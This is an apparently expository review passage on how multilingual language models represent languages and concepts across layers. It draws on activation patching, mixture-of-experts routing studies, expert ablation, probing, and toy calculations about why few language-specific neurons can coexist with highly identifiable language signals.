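The logit lens only reads a model's hidden states, while *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) changes them using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In its first experiment, one prompt is for translating a word from German to Italian, and the other is for translating a different word from French to Chinese. The study copies the hidden state at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and checks which word the model outputs.

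Suppose the first prompt asks for the Italian for "Zitrone" (lemon) and the second for the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). After copying at an early layer, the model still writes 花, the Chinese for flower. After copying at a late layer, it writes "limone", taking both the language and the concept from the first prompt. In between, the language changes before the concept does, and the model writes "fiore", the Italian for flower. The experiment covered 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts in the first prompts and 38 in the second.

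Here the last token's hidden state contains the output language before it contains the concept, and the lens can already detect the concept around the middle of the network. Working out the output language late is therefore unlikely to be the main reason language-specific neurons cluster in the last layers, at least when the prompt makes the target language clear.

The same study found that the concept could also be changed without changing the language. Replacing the hidden state for a concept with an average over several languages improved the model's translation of that concept. If each language had its own representation of "lemon", the average should have been less useful. This is strong evidence for shared concepts, although the test covers only the translation of single words.

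*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), named after a neuroscience theory in which a central hub connects regions for different senses, reports a similar pattern for a wider range of inputs. Texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states in the intermediate layers, and the lens can decode those states into the model's dominant language. Models that process images or audio behave similarly. In addition, changing the hidden states in English terms while a model processed text in another language shifted the output in the corresponding way. This is better evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the later layers respond to what the languages share.

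Circuit studies trace how a model's learned features influence each other. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activate many of the same features for size and for opposites, alongside separate features for the language. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produces a synonym in the language of each prompt, but the "synonym" features must be set to several times their normal strength. For translations of the same paragraph, the active features overlap most in the middle of the model. English still has an advantage there, because the shared features raise the scores of English words more directly.

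*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) helps explain how information about the language passes from a model's early layers to its final ones. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward blocks with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the models studied, a small group of features in the final layers fires very often and picks up the language information from the early layers. Changing these features can suppress one language and replace it with another.

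This fits the idea that the running sum carries information about the language from the early layers to the end. The frequent firing also matches the neurons that LAPE finds in the late cluster. But these features only partly explain the choice of words, and a transcoder only approximates the model.

### Which experts a model uses for each language

Mixture-of-experts models let researchers compare languages without selecting any neurons. Each layer in these models has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two languages use the same experts, they share at least that part of the model.

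Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared translations of the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. For each sentence, they averaged the router's probabilities over all $L$ tokens:

$$q = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t$$

Here $p_t$ lists the probability of each expert for token $t$. They then measured how far $q$ for one language diverged from $q$ for the English version, correcting for the fact that routing concentrates on fewer experts in later layers.

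In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the divergence is high in the first and last layers and low in the middle ones for every language. GPT-OSS-20B also shows a clear U-shape, with the largest differences in the first layers. Phi-3.5-MoE shows it only from the third layer on, because its first layer sends every language to the same few experts. OLMoE was trained to handle only English, and it shows no U-shape for most languages. The exceptions are French and Chinese, which it can process to some extent.

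The U-shape in routing seems to be related to language in particular. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared English texts by topic, they found that routing for medicine and maths diverged from routing for general text most in the middle layers, although this pattern was weaker. If the first and last layers reacted more strongly to any difference between texts, routing would have diverged most in those layers for topics too.

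Languages that a model understands well tend to use the same middle-layer experts as English. The correlation between a language's routing divergence from English and the model's reading comprehension in that language is between −0.80 and −0.95 in the middle layers of OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS. Bambara, which the models hardly understand, diverges from English throughout. Sharing experts could help a model understand a language, or a model might have to understand a language before it can route text to the right experts.

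To test the first possibility, Bandarkar and colleagues found the experts that a model uses for English maths or medical text and made the router favour them in the middle layers when it processed other languages. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Maths, other languages | Maths, English | Medicine, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0 | 95.2 → 94.8 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
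| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | 88.0 → 85.6 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 → 71.5 | 89.6 → 89.2 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

The gains in other languages suggest that the model already had useful experts that it underused in those languages. The gains don't come from a general boost to mathematical ability, because English maths scores fell slightly. The same kind of intervention slightly outside the middle layers made results worse.

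The gains are small, however, and vary a lot between languages. Qwen3's score rose by 3.6 points in French but fell by 4.4 in Thai. Each language had 250 maths questions, so one point is two or three questions. For each model, Bandarkar and colleagues also tuned the strength of the intervention and the cutoff for choosing experts, which could account for part of such small gains.

### Switching off experts at each depth

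Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, went further and blocked experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used mainly for one language. They found many of these in the early layers, fewer in the middle and more again near the end. They blocked one language's experts in one group of layers at a time, then tested the model on maths problems in that language. These are the averages over eight languages, in per cent:

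| Experts blocked | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 90.9 |
| Early | 73.1 | 92.0 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 90.6 |
| Late | 78.4 | 56.9 |

Without its early experts, the model often misread the question but still answered in the right language. It could usually solve the problem without its late experts, but it often wrote in the wrong language. The share of French questions it answered in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while the share it answered correctly rose slightly. These results separate reading from writing much better than the neuron ablations by Zhao and colleagues, in which the late stage was only two or three layers.

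The effect of the early experts depends heavily on the language. Accuracy fell by 48 points in Swahili and 31 in Bengali, but by an average of only 2 points in the other six languages. The model evidently handles German and French with early experts that several languages share. This fits the idea that a language doesn't always need its own components to be encoded.

Blocking the middle experts had little effect, but there were also fewer of them. Blocking the same number in every group of layers would be a fairer comparison. The results do depend on the language, since blocking another language's experts hardly changed anything.

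Chen and colleagues also steered the middle layers towards experts used for English, which raised maths scores in six other languages by 1.9 points on average. Most of this gain came from Swahili, which rose by 7.2 points. The other five languages rose by 0.8 points on average.

Routing near the output is also consistent with the neuron counts there. Bandarkar and colleagues found that in the last layers, a model sends most tokens of a non-English language to the same few experts but spreads English tokens across more of them. LAPE also identifies late-layer neurons that fire on many of the tokens in one language's text, and very few of these neurons are specific to English.

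Routing is limited as evidence because an expert contains many neurons, so French and Japanese could use the same expert but different neurons inside it. Averaging over a sentence also preserves a lot of information about the sentence's tokens, so the divergence in the first layers could come largely from differences between tokens, as the tokenizer explanation of the early cluster would predict.

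### Language remains identifiable throughout

The evidence so far shows that languages share much of the processing in the middle layers, but those layers can still keep information about which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn trained probes on Llama 3.2 1B that identify the language almost as well from the middle layers as from the first. They represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states and used 5,000 sentences per language, holding back a fifth for testing.

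Script probably helps the probes a lot. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scores at least 0.99 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares Devanagari with several other languages, scores between 0.74 and 0.77. English drops from 0.94 in the eighth layer to 0.88 in the tenth and eleventh, then recovers. The drop is consistent with other languages coming closer to English in those layers, but six points in one small model is weak evidence.

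Averaging the hidden states over all the tokens makes it easier for a probe to identify the language. In the first layer, the average is still close to a summary of which tokens the sentence contains, which is often enough to identify the language. Since each layer adds to the hidden state, much of this summary could remain in the middle layers. The probe might then be detecting French words carried over from the first layer, even if no middle layer processes the text as French.

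In another experiment, Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). They put a clearly French sentence in front of each one and averaged the hidden states over only the original sentence's tokens. These hidden states moved towards the French average, and more so in the middle layers than in the first or last. The original words had not changed, so the information about French must have come from the context through attention. This suggests that the middle layers carry more than the identity of each word.

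*CLaS-Bench* differs on the early layers, concluding that language-specific information in the 8B Llama 3.1 emerges mainly in the second half of the network. Its probes pass 99% accuracy only from layer 14 on, and the average vectors of different languages become steadily less similar with depth. If these probes use single tokens, that could explain the difference. A token such as "no" may belong to several languages until attention brings in the context, whereas a whole sentence usually contains enough words to identify the language.

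### How translations can be similar and still be easy to tell apart

Martins and Dunn found that nearly every parliamentary sentence they tested was closest to the average for its own language. They conclude that language remains the main factor organising the hidden states even when the content is the same, but the test does not fully support that conclusion.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the hidden state of a sentence is

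$$h = c + v_k$$

where $c$ is the content, which is the same in every translation, and $v_k$ is a fixed vector for the language. Let $c$ have length 1 and point in a random direction among the model's 2,048 dimensions. Let each $v_k$ have length 0.3, at right angles to the others. Ignoring small chance overlaps, the cosine similarities are:

| Compared with a Portuguese sentence | Cosine similarity |
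|---|---|
| Its Spanish translation | 0.92 |
| An unrelated Portuguese sentence | 0.08 |
| The average of all Portuguese sentences | 0.29 |
| The average of all Spanish sentences | 0.00 |

The sentence is much closer to its translation than to other Portuguese sentences, so content dominates. But averaging over many sentences cancels out the content and leaves only the language vector. Chance overlaps change the last two similarities by only about 0.02, so almost every sentence is still closest to the average of its own language. The test would give almost the same result whether language made up most of the hidden state or only a small part of it.

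A better test would be whether a Portuguese sentence is closer to its Spanish translation or to an unrelated Portuguese sentence. The result could well change with depth, even though the comparison with averages stays near 99% throughout.

Martins and Dunn standardised the vectors separately for each layer, which makes changes in strength even harder to see. If they did this for each dimension, as is usual, a dimension that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. A language signal and the dimensions that carry it could then both shrink to a tenth of their original size in the middle layers without changing the results.

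How close a sentence is to each average also depends on more than language. In layer 15, all the ambiguous sentences were closest to the French average, with or without a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence in front. The ambiguous sentences were short and based on news reports, while the averages came from parliamentary speeches, so style or length may have affected the result.

### Why few neurons can go with a lot of information

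The same reasoning applies to neurons. Each neuron multiplies the hidden state by its own pattern, so adding a language vector shifts the input of nearly every neuron a little. Suppose the values of one neuron follow a bell curve in both French and Spanish, with averages only 0.1 standard deviations apart. The best guess about the language from that neuron alone is right with probability $\Phi(0.05)$, or 52%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $n$ independent neurons with the same shift, the accuracy is

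$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

| Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 2,200 | 99% |

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so a probe could identify the language almost perfectly by combining many of them, even if no single neuron counted as language-specific.

The usual methods would not come close to selecting any of these neurons. If one fires on 20% of tokens in six languages, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises its rate in the seventh to about 23%. The entropy of its firing rates across the seven languages is then 1.945 nats, just below the maximum of 1.946. The distribution-aware method of 2026, which compares full histograms, would miss it too. The neuron's histogram in the seventh language overlaps its histogram in the others by 96%. In Llama 3.1, the overlap would have to fall to about 40% to reach the method's cutoff,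 which would take a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations.

Real neurons are not independent. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of just 0.01, simply adding up 1,000 of them gives an accuracy of 68% instead of 94%, and adding more neurons would never raise it above about 69%. A trained probe can often do better by giving some neurons negative weights to cancel what they have in common. Averaging over a sentence also helps. With 25 independent tokens, the shift in each neuron grows from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, and 100 independent neurons are then enough for 99% accuracy.

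The calculation shows that the results are compatible, but not that real models work this way. One could check by removing the neurons that LAPE selects in a middle layer and training a new probe on the rest. If the new probe did as well as the original, the information would have to be spread across neurons that LAPE does not select.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that the model does not use. In *CLaS-Bench*'s steering experiments, adding the direction that a probe uses to recognise the target language worked much less well than adding the difference between the average hidden states of two languages. Both methods used layer 20 of Llama 3.1 and a vector of the same length. The probe's direction scored 48.6 out of 100 and the difference between averages scored 84.5, on a measure that combines how often the answer is in the target language with how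 relevant it is.

So the direction that best identifies a language differs from the one that best makes the model write in it. A probe is trained to separate the languages as reliably as possible, so it may use small differences that don't affect the later layers. But the first method's success shows that some of the language information at layer 20 does affect them.

Steering also works at early layers, where even a weak push gives a score above 80. Later layers need a stronger push, perhaps partly because hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so a push of the same length has less effect. A change made at an early layer has to pass through the middle layers to reach the output, so the middle layers can carry the choice of language even if they don't use it.

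One could test whether the middle layers use the language information they carry by removing the language vector from the hidden state at the start of those layers and restoring it at the end. If the model still answered correctly and in the right language, the middle layers would only be carrying the information. If it made more mistakes, particularly with grammar or with facts it can recall in only one language, those layers would be using it. Llama 3.2 1B would be a good place to start, because the evidence that language stays identifiable in every layer comes from that one small model. Larger models would need the same test, since they may separate language from content more cleanly.
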